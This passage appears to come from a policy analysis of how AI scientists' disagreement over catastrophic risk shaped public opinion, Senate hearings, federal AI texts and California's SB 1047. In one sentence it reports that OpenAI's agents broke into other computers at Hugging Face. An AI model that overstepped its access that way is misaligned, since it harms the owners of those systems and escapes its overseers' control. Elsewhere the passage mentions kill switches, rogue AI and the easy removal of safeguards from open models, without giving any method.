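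A single bill can draw all three responses. Its sponsor might revise it to satisfy academic critics, a governor might then cite one of the remaining critics to justify a veto, and the legislature might wait for experts to agree before trying again.

### Does dissent lower public support?

Politicians also watch voters, and most experiments on expert disagreement have used members of the public. *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions about scientific agreement* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011) found that Americans who thought climate scientists disagreed were less likely to support climate policy. McCright (2013) found the same link in a national survey from March 2012. But political orientation also influenced how much agreement people thought there was. A voter's dislike of regulation may therefore lead them to think that scientists disagree, rather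 than the reverse.

An experiment can test whether dissent itself lowers public support, since the researcher decides who hears about it. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) gave respondents different accounts of how certain the scientists were. Even modest dissent lowered support for an environmental policy. This suggests that a few well-known skeptics could weaken support for an AI law, but also that each additional skeptic may matter less, since dissent among AI researchers is already substantial.

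Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested what happens when journalists quote one expert from each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), he used questions on which a panel of economists had voted, including some where nearly all of them agreed and others where they were split. Every participant saw the full vote count, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Even with the count available, those who read the comments saw less agreement overall and were worse at telling which questions the economists agreed on. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on those questions to guide government policy.

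The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* uses a similar format. Its editors asked five experts, and three said no. The field is divided, so this is not false balance in Koehler's sense. But sorting experts into yes and no is still misleading, because many researchers in the surveys gave the worst outcome a 5 or 10% chance, which doesn't clearly fit either answer.

Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the opposite treatment, telling people that experts agree, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Some of the 1,104 Americans in their experiment read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening. These participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points more than a control group's. The researchers call perceived consensus a gateway belief because, in their model,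 it changes people's beliefs and worry about the climate, which in turn change their support for action. They reported the same sequence of effects in a 2019 replication with 6,301 people.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, replied in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017) that only the first link was well supported. The message clearly changed what people thought scientists believed, but Kahan found no meaningful difference between the two groups in support for action. The statistical model can show a path from perceived consensus to support because people who see more agreement also tend to favor action, but that correlation existed before anyone read the message. The later replication did find small effects on support.

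Kahan had an alternative explanation, which he and two colleagues had tested on 1,500 Americans in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They described a scientist with excellent credentials and varied only whether he thought a risk was high or low. Participants were much more likely to accept him as a real expert when his conclusion fit their cultural values. Nelkin had observed the same thing among the neighbors of a power plant. The politics surrounding a science can also weaken a consensus message. In an experiment with 1,329 Americans in July 2014, a consensus statement lost its effect on nearly all partisans after they were reminded how political climate science had become.

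Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment testing how conflicting expert messages about AI catastrophe affect people's support for a law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that discord among AI experts contributes to the public's conflicted views, but does not test this. The closest experiments tested warnings without opposing messages. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

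The existential items raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. People remained more worried about present harms. Mitchell and others have argued that talk of extinction distracts from those harms, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In one study there were hints that people thought present harms less serious after reading about extinction, but the larger follow-up did not repeat the result. The studies measured readers' opinions, so they can't rule out that talk of extinction distracts a legislature, where time is limited.

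*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of political messages on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The people who ran the test work for advocacy and communications groups, so they have expertise in messaging but may also have wanted a reason to change their message. If their findings are right, public demand for laws on catastrophic risk could be weak because voters care more about other issues, even without the influence of skeptical scientists.

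### The Munk Debate

The two camps came closest to a public test on 22 June 2023, when Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains votes wins. In the first vote, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds.

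Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points to the skeptics, which would make the final vote 64% to 36%. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives a swing of 4 points, and another account gives a final vote of 61% to 39%. All three accounts show a shift toward the skeptics, with most voters still siding with Bengio and Tegmark.

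The skeptics won by the rules, but the result provides almost no evidence that they persuaded people. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. Nobody has published how many people replied. If no one in the hall had changed sides, but supporters of the motion had been about one eighth less likely to reply than opponents, measured support for the motion would still have fallen from 67% to 64%.

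Even a complete count would have been hard to interpret, because the majority has more people to lose. If the same share *x* of each side switches, the majority shrinks by

0.67*x* − 0.33*x* = 0.34*x*

Only about 9% of each side then has to switch to produce a 3-point swing, even if neither team is more persuasive than the other. The net swing is also not the share of people who changed their minds, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) states that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their minds, but a 3-point swing is compatible with anything from 3% to 69% of the audience changing sides.

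It is also unclear what the votes meant. *Munk AI debate* complains that all four speakers kept drifting from the motion to other questions: whether language models would lead to dangerous AI, how soon it might arrive, what governments should do, and whether present harms deserved more attention. A listener could have voted with the skeptics on any of these grounds. A listener who accepted LeCun's view that people would solve the problem might also have voted either way, since, as *Munk AI debate* points out, a fire brigade treats a fire that could spread through a city as a serious threat because its job is to stop it.

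A talk at Harvard in March 2026 produced a much larger shift in the other direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after hearing Nate Soares warn of extinction. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and 29 of the 35 who changed their answers raised them. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and the rest made no change.

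The comparison is consistent with the idea that an opposing expert cancels much of a warning's effect on newcomers, but it doesn't establish that Soares succeeded because no opponent like LeCun was there to answer him. The moderator raised objections, the survey had no control group, and the audience had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may have given the answer they thought was expected, and Soares is one of the two people who reported the results. A proper test would randomly assign similar people to hear Soares with or without an opponent.

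### Are the skeptics merchants of doubt?

People who think the skeptics are blocking sensible laws sometimes compare them to the scientists in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The book is about a few American physicists, chiefly Frederick Seitz, Fred Singer, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, who disputed the evidence on a series of hazards, including acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke and global warming. Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences and later oversaw a research program for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. Oreskes and Conway argue that these men feared regulation as a step towards socialism, and that journalists who wanted balance gave them far more space than their evidence deserved. The men could succeed without winning the scientific argument, as long as the public thought scientists still disagreed.

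Some of this fits the AI scientists who dispute catastrophic risk. LeCun and Ng are eminent scientists, they object to regulation partly in the name of freedom, and reporters can easily write a story around one famous name on each side. Their doubts also help companies that oppose certain rules. Ding and colleagues note that organized opponents of climate laws deliberately spread the belief that scientists disagreed. An AI company that wanted to do the same could publicize real disagreement.

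But a scientist who looks at the evidence on AI and doubts a forecast of catastrophe is not doing what the physicists in *Merchants of Doubt* did. They denied what other scientists had established. By the time Seitz and his colleagues attacked climate science, researchers had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air for decades. Doctors had also counted the deaths of smokers. There are no past cases of human extinction by AI from which to estimate the risk, and about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave extinction or permanent disempowerment less than a 10% chance. METR's time horizons are real data, but they measure the tasks that models can finish, not whether people can control the models.

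The people are different too. Seitz was a physicist who gave opinions on cancer, whereas LeCun helped invent the technology in dispute. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that theirs might lead to extinction. LeCun's claim that few colleagues believed the doomsday scenarios also understated the disagreement in his field, rather than exaggerating it as the tobacco industry had done.

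The comparison could become fairer for particular claims. A skeptic who still insisted that language models cannot complete long tasks would already be disputing a measurement. But the political effect that Oreskes and Conway describe does not depend on bad faith. In 1975, Nelkin saw honest experts cancel out each other's influence. A senator has the same excuse to do nothing whether the disagreement is between two sincere scientists or between a scientist and a lobbyist.

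### How to tell whether a scientist changed a decision

Nobody can rerun a vote in Congress without Yann LeCun to see whether he affected the result. Political scientists often handle this problem with process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for evidence of the steps it implies and checking whether other causes explain that evidence better. If a scientist's letter changed a bill, somebody with power over the bill should have learned of the letter, then changed position and altered the text accordingly. Each step can leave a record in emails, drafts, diaries or interviews.

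Traces differ in value. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) calls a trace that must exist if the claim is true a hoop test. A claim that fails it is in serious trouble, but passing proves little. A smoking gun is a trace that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Finding one is strong support, though the claim can survive without it. Bayes' rule expresses the general principle:

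odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | influence) / P(evidence | no influence)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a scientist influenced a governor's decision (all numbers here are invented). If the governor had an 80% chance of quoting the scientist in a speech under real influence, and a 60% chance when merely seeking support for a decision already made, a quote raises the probability of influence only from 50% to 57%. A new draft that copies an unusual clause from the scientist's private letter would be stronger evidence. If that had a 20% chance of happening under influence and a 2% chance otherwise, it would raise the probability from 50% to 91%. Such copying is rare even under influence, so finding no copied clause would lower the probability only to about 45%.

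Four checks apply this reasoning to the AI cases.

A scientist's advice can only have influenced a politician's decision if it came before the politician made up their mind, which may be months before the vote. This is a hoop test, meaning that failing it rules out influence but passing it does not prove influence. The scientist may also have given advice privately before speaking publicly, so a late newspaper article does not prove that the advice came late.

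A politician publicly quoting a scientist who disputes catastrophic risk is weak evidence that the scientist influenced them, because a politician who had already made up their mind would be just as likely to quote a scientist who agreed. An internal memo citing the scientist is stronger evidence, since it isn't written to impress voters. Ten speeches that repeat the same quotation from one briefing paper should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

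Meetings, testimony and seats on advisory bodies show that a scientist could have made the case to someone with power. But politicians tend to invite people they already agree with, so this access may be a result of a policy decision rather than its cause. A scientist without access could still have influenced policy, because officials can read op-eds.

Expert advice is only one possible cause of a policy. Posner and Conlan's *The Politics of Expertise* describes four pathways through which US federal policy gets made. They differ in whether people mobilize specialists or the mass public, and in whether they do so mainly through organizations or ideas. The expert pathway relies on specialists and their ideas. It competes with a pluralist pathway of organized interest groups, a partisan one of parties and their leaders, and a symbolic one of simple ideas with mass appeal. In AI policy, company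 lobbying belongs mainly to the pluralist pathway, party ideology to the partisan one, and much of the talk about beating China to the symbolic one.

Scientists' influence is hardest to judge when all four pathways lead to the same result. If skeptical scientists, large companies and the governing party all oppose a bill, and fear of China also counts against it, its failure is almost no evidence of the scientists' influence. The best evidence comes from issues on which these groups disagree. For example, scientists are the likely source of an exemption for university researchers that no company lobbied for. Lobbyists probably mattered more than scientists if politicians quote LeCun only when he agrees with industry.

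## How did the two camps make their case to Congress in 2023 and 2024?

Bengio and LeCun testified to the US Senate eight weeks apart in 2023. In July Bengio appeared with Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who shared his alarm. In September LeCun appeared before a different committee with two national security specialists. In December Bengio and Russell joined Ng at a private Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk in 2023 or 2024. But it also failed to pass most other technology bills, including one whose aims scientists in both camps supported, so the scientists' disagreement may explain less of its inaction than it seems to.

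### Bengio, Russell and Amodei before the Judiciary subcommittee

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing of 25 July 2023 with Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee. They called no skeptic. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal said he had already concluded that the country needed some kind of AI agency, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He also said senators were building agreement on rules that included licenses for companies doing high-risk AI work.

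The witnesses asked for similar measures. Amodei wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, because he expected that within two or three years AI could supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. He didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests. Bengio wanted licenses, independent audits, and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. He thought the right rules might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100, though he did not explain the figure. Russell supported an agency and licensing, and proposed that the government force companies to withdraw systems that violated certain rules. He also wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face three years later.

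Bengio may have influenced one detail of Blumenthal's plan. Bengio asked for research on countermeasures against rogue AI, arguing that no regulation would stop everyone. Blumenthal, who had read the witnesses' testimony in advance, said in his opening that the agency should also invest in countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". Regulators don't usually do this, so the match is better evidence of Bengio's influence than Blumenthal's support for licensing, which fit what he already wanted.

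The other senators mostly turned the discussion to harms closer to their own work. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake election videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about Nashville musicians. Hawley pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic and said his nightmare was AI controlled by "one or two or three corporations". LeCun fears the same thing, but he thinks licensing would cause it. Blumenthal also worried that companies would capture the new agency, so he wanted to let citizens sue the companies as well.

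Blumenthal agreed with the advocates of limits only in part. He said of the pause that some experts had requested, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. He was more receptive to limits on open weights, and he and Hawley had already written to Meta about its LLaMA model. Bengio told him that one immediate step would be to stop releasing large trained models, and nobody from Meta was at the hearing to respond. Amodei said that the open models released so far posed fairly limited risks, but that he was concerned about where they were heading.

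In September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a license from an independent body. It was the closest any senators came that year to what Bengio and Russell had asked for, but Congress never voted on it.

### LeCun before the Intelligence Committee

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the 19 September hearing on AI and national security. LeCun testified as Meta's chief AI scientist. The other witnesses were Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists 14 senators as present, compared with five in July.

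*Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) does not mention extinction, even to deny the risk. LeCun said language models had limited ability to reason and were far from human intelligence, but most of his argument was about openness and American leadership. If American companies shared their basic models, he argued, researchers everywhere would find the flaws, industry would build on an American standard, and the United States would improve its models faster than its rivals could copy them. He welcomed common standards for transparency and adversarial testing, and praised the voluntary commitments Meta and other companies had made to the White House.

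This was a good case to put to the Intelligence Committee, whose members worry about China, but it did not answer the July testimony. In *Transcript*, an unofficial record of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023), LeCun tells Jon Ossoff that the government should neither require open-source AI nor regulate it "out of existence". None of the senators who questioned LeCun asked about Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate, who had told the Senate that releasing powerful models would make them available to bad actors.

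LeCun had little to say about specific legislation, a weakness that Haas's theory predicts for the skeptics. When Ron Wyden asked whether Meta would support his bill requiring companies to test their algorithms for bias, LeCun said he agreed with the principles but did not know the details, and offered to put Wyden in touch with Meta's staff. When asked about the European AI law, he said he knew too little about it to comment further.

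LeCun's fellow witnesses did not fully support him either. Ding agreed that openness spreads technology but doubted that it was the best way to reduce harm from the most powerful models. He preferred access through a company's servers, which lets the developer set rules for use. Jensen thought the country would need something like the Food and Drug Administration for AI. Senator Warner compared LeCun's talk of "democratizing access" with the promises of early social media companies, and asked whether vendors alone should weigh the risks and benefits of their products. LeCun replied that regulation exists for products on the market, repeating the distinction he had made in April between products and research.

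Some senators were already skeptical of broad rules. John Cornyn asked Ding why the government should regulate AI instead of the sectors that use it. He cited no scientist, and Ng made the same argument in his Senate statement eleven weeks later. Marco Rubio doubted that the country could safely accept limits that an enemy did not share. Angus King, an independent from Maine, asked the witnesses which problems Congress should address, because he was still "searching for the problem that we're trying to solve".

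Ossoff came closest to commenting on the dispute. He told Ding that the conversation was "a little bit overweight risk" and might lead Congress to hold back useful technology. He had heard the opposite case at the July hearing. He did not credit LeCun, and his next question was about the dangers of adopting AI too fast.

### Ng and Bengio in the same room

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, organized nine AI Insight Forums in 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* notes that the forums were private, so the record of the eighth, on 6 December, consists mainly of written submissions and comments to reporters.

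*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists 15 participants besides Schumer. They included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Ng's side included Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hodan Omaar, a technology policy analyst. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar urged senators to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims". OpenAI and Anthropic also sent representatives. Rounds and Heinrich had attended LeCun's hearing, so two of the forum's four hosts had now heard the leading scientists on both sides.

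Before either camp spoke, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, took a position between them. He asked everyone to drop their usual comparisons, saying that AI was not as innocuous as electricity, nor in most uses as dangerous as nuclear power. That ruled out the electricity comparison, which comes first in Ng's written statement, and the nuclear one, which Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, uses among others as a model for making developers prove that their systems are safe.

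Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, and Ng answered many of the same questions.

| Question | Ng | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause extinction? | Sees no plausible path | Considers catastrophe a distinct possibility, not a remote one |
| What should the law cover? | Applications, with stricter rules for those with more users | The most capable models, before full training and again before deployment |
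| Is training computation a useful measure? | No, it is like judging motors by horsepower | Yes, as a proxy that regulators update |
| Who decides whether to release weights? | Developers, since openness probably makes AI safer | A regulator, for powerful models |
| What should the public pay for? | Agencies that estimate the odds of each disaster | Several nonprofit laboratories that work on safety and defenses |
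| What should companies disclose? | Data from the largest platforms | The location and use of advanced models and chips |
| What could concentrate power? | Rules that keep out new competitors | One closed system far ahead of all others |
| Was Biden's executive order right? | No, its computation threshold was a mistake | It was an important first step but imposed no controls |

Bengio and Ng also treated expert opinion differently. Bengio supported his case by pointing out that he, Hinton and LeCun, who was in the other camp, all expected human-level AI within a few years to a few decades. Ng asked senators not to average experts' opinions, because people, including some AI scientists, overestimate very unlikely events. This was an awkward argument for him to make, since the senators had invited him as an expert too.

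The two camps disagreed most deeply over who should bear the burden of proof. Ng said he could no more prove that AI won't kill everyone than prove that radio waves from Earth won't attract murderous aliens. He left it to government agencies to work out the odds. Bengio thought it would be a mistake to make the government search for the dangers, and wanted developers to show that a very powerful system was safe enough, as drug companies must for a new medicine.

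Ng's approach lets the company go ahead when nobody can measure the risk, while Bengio's stops it. American law already followed Ng's approach, so it suited him if Congress did nothing. One weakness in Bengio's comparison with medicines is that regulators know how to run a drug trial, whereas Amodei had told the July hearing that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. For the most capable models, Bengio's rule might amount to a ban until that science improved. Bengio would probably accept that, but few senators had said they would.

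Russell's proposal had a more practical problem. He wanted regulators to be able to shut down every copy of an open-source system that broke certain rules, which would require each copy to register itself and contain code that could shut it down. Someone planning to misuse the system could delete that code.

Afterwards the hosts stressed agreement. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer said that unchecked AI posed both immediate and long-term risks. He added that competition among open-source developers could help with safety, but only if the leading developers worked in a more modular way. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he told reporters that the panelists had been calmer than many public warnings. Young said it would be easy to sort the risk into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", apparently as a warning against doing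 so. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports that Rounds had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them.

### Two letters for openness

The skeptics had also campaigned outside the hearings. On 31 October 2023, the day before Britain's AI safety summit opened, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. LeCun and Ng signed it, but Hinton, Bengio and Russell did not. The signatories granted that people can abuse open models, but said that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight corporate control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Ng included a link to the statement in his December submission to the Senate.

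The second letter, a few days later, was addressed to President Biden. Casado and others at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, organized it in response to the executive order of 30 October. Many investors and company founders signed it, and LeCun was the best-known scientist to do so. The signatories objected that the order defined powerful models so broadly that small companies and open-source developers would face reporting duties designed for large firms.

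They had some reason to worry, because the definition covered models with tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious security risks. But until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, companies had to report only on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 2, had 70 billion parameters and had trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is

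6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The threshold was more than 100 times higher, so the reporting duty did not yet apply to the models the signatories were defending. Their fear that officials might extend the rule was still reasonable.

The two letters made similar arguments, but Mozilla's supported public scrutiny and independent research, while the letter to Biden mainly supported companies. A politician who heard that LeCun was associated with both could easily have missed the difference.

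### Four federal texts

Biden's executive order included a reporting requirement, which gave advocates of limits part of what they had asked for. But the order created no license and gave no agency the power to stop a release, which is why Bengio called it only a first step. It also directed the Commerce Department to study the benefits and risks of open weights before anyone restricted them. Both letters came after the order, so neither can have prompted that study.

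The 10^26 figure had appeared as an example in a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Bengio cited the paper in December when he explained thresholds, and the figure probably did not come from him or Russell. If officials took the number from the paper, LeCun had some grounds for saying that large companies were helping to write the rules, although those companies would also be the first to have to report.

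In May 2024 Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their Senate roadmap. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense. On catastrophic risk, they mostly asked for more work from congressional committees, which were to consider when a model would need testing before release, compare open and closed models, and find out how likely human-level AI was and how dangerous it would be. The senators included Bengio's question without adopting his answer, and they credited the forums as a whole instead of naming a scientist as the authority for each proposal.

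In a July 2024 report, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for specific dangers and be ready to act if the evidence changed. The department relied on the idea of marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Its report cited a February 2024 paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues that set out a method for judging marginal risk.

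The idea would support restricting an open model that gave people much more help with a pathogen than a library did, so it doesn't show that open models are harmless. If a model gave no more help than a library, restricting it would achieve little. Commerce officials accepted that either could be true, so they rejected Bengio's demand for permission in advance without adopting LeCun's view that openness is the way to safety.

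The House task force on AI published its report in December 2024. Its co-chairs were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. They and 22 colleagues favored regulating AI sector by sector through existing agencies, as Ng and Cornyn had. They found little evidence for restricting open models but advised Congress to keep monitoring the risks. The report has chapters on farming, health care and other subjects, but none on extinction or loss of control. Lieu evidently did not yet think the extinction risk required a licensing law.

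### What Congress did with the disagreement

Senators heard both camps and then called for more study, but the public record offers little sign that any of them backed away from a law and cited the scientists' disagreement as a reason. Blumenthal and Hawley kept pushing for licensing after LeCun testified. King and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, both questioned LeCun in September 2023. In April 2024 they joined Mitt Romney and Jack Reed in proposing federal oversight of models that might help people make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons.

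Congress also failed to act where scientists agreed. In July 2023 Klobuchar asked the witnesses about the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill to make social media companies share data with researchers. Russell called access to the data "absolutely crucial", and Bengio also spoke in favor of independent researchers. In December Ng called the same bill a good step and asked Congress to extend it beyond social media. The bill did not become law. Amodei and Ng both wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to measure AI risks. In March 2024 Congress cut NIST's total budget by about a tenth, but allowed up to $10 million for a new AI safety institute there.

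In July 2023, Hawley complained of "absolutely zero movement" on serious laws for large technology companies, years after social media became a political issue. A catastrophic-risk bill would therefore probably have failed even if LeCun and Ng had supported it. Their dissent may have lowered its chances further, but there is no good way to measure by how much from the events of 2023 and 2024.

Lawmakers' preference for experts who agreed with them explains who got invited better than it explains what passed. Blumenthal already wanted an AI agency and called three witnesses who also wanted rules. Cornyn already preferred to regulate by sector. Yet no senator at LeCun's hearing used his name to dismiss the danger, and his name doesn't appear for that purpose in any of the four federal texts.

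The best evidence of scientists' influence concerns open weights. Their influence there was closest to revising a policy, although officials had not yet adopted a rule to revise. In 2023 Bengio asked for a regulator to decide on the release of powerful models, and Blumenthal and Hawley were receptive. By the end of 2024, officials and House members from both parties had settled on monitoring instead. The Commerce Department's use of marginal risk is good evidence of scientists' influence, because it is a specific method with known authors. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted the same result and had far more money to pursue it, so Kapoor and Narayanan may have supplied the reasoning for a decision that lobbying had made easier. Their reasoning still affected the policy's content, since it left the government free to restrict a model once someone showed that it added enough danger.

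## Did skeptical scientists bring about the veto of California's SB 1047?

Congress never voted on a bill to address catastrophic AI risk in 2023 or 2024, but California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The skeptics Li, Ng and LeCun had opposed the bill, while Hinton, Bengio and Russell had urged Newsom to sign it. Most of the people involved gave their reasons in dated letters, and this record suggests that the skeptics did less to cause the veto than their prominence implies, and more to shape the law that California adopted a year later.

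### What the bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing. Meta's largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1, had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the bill would not have applied to a successor unless it used about 2.6 times as much. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spending more than $10 million. The bill, introduced by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have regulated a handful of rich companies and the models they were about to build.

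His bill dealt with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test that Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues had proposed for open-weight models.

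Before training a covered model, developers would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for critical harms. They would have to publish the protocol with trade secrets removed, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, outside auditors would check their compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue them. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. Wiener also proposed CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers and start-ups.

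### What changed in August

Wiener amended the bill many times. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two versions from June, one from July and two from August. The most important changes came on 15 August, when the Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed the bill. They appeared in print four days later.

Until then, the attorney general could have sued a developer for careless safety practices before anything went wrong. Afterwards, the state would generally have had to wait for harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for this change, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that Industry Insider reprinted. Wiener also dropped a planned agency for large models and the threat of perjury charges against developers who lied about safety. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

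Academics may have influenced the bill's standard of care. Researchers at Caltech had complained that nobody could guarantee a model's safety in every use. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024), a commentary that mostly defends the bill, points out that the text at the time required only "reasonable assurance" and explained that this did not mean certainty. Wiener nevertheless replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. According to the commentary, the misreading of "reasonable assurance" as a guarantee probably contributed to the change.

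### Was Li right about the kill switch?

The best-known scientific attack on the bill was *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024), an opinion article published in Fortune on 6 August. Li argued that the bill would make developers liable for uses they could not predict, ignored bias and deepfakes, and set an "arbitrary threshold". Her most quoted objection was that every model above the threshold would need a kill switch. She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete, and that students would lose access to the open-weight models they learn from. She did not dispute that AI could cause a catastrophe.

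Whether the bill required developers to be able to shut down models that others had downloaded depended on its definition of a "full shutdown". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists what a developer had to be able to stop: training, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The words "controlled by a developer" clearly applied to derivatives, but it was unclear whether they also applied to the model itself. The committee's staff assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch, but their summary of the definition left this uncertain.

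Brookings calls the text ambiguous, which seems fair, though Li chose the less likely reading. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so the shutdown duty did not cover a copy on a student's computer, which the developer did not control, unless a court gave more weight to the unqualified phrase "a covered model". In August, nine days after Li's article, Wiener removed the doubt by adding "controlled by a developer" after that phrase too. The amendment closely matches her complaint, but the June analysis shows that the complaint was at least seven weeks older than her article, so she was probably not the only cause of the amendment. CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, still listed "Kill Switch Requirements" among its objections in September, alongside the duties on computing clusters.

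Li's argument about the bill's indirect effects was stronger. The duty of reasonable care covered what other people might do with a model, and Brookings notes that someone could remove the safeguards from the leading open models then available in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might have decided that releasing a dangerous model with safeguards so easy to remove was careless. Universities could therefore have lost access to the largest open models, even though, as Li acknowledged, the models they trained themselves fell below the threshold.

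### Who cited whom

The day after Li's article appeared, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) circulated it in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Two days later, CalChamber (2024) presented Li's objections alongside those of a new ally, Zoe Lofgren, a congresswoman from San Jose and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee.

Lofgren had written to Wiener on 7 August, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and predicted that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models. Her objection resembles Li's, but she did not cite Li. The objection was already common, and a three-page letter with footnotes probably took longer than a day to prepare. Lofgren cited the Kapoor and Narayanan paper on marginal risk to support her claim that there was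 little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. She also relied on the Commerce Department's July advice not to restrict open-weight models.

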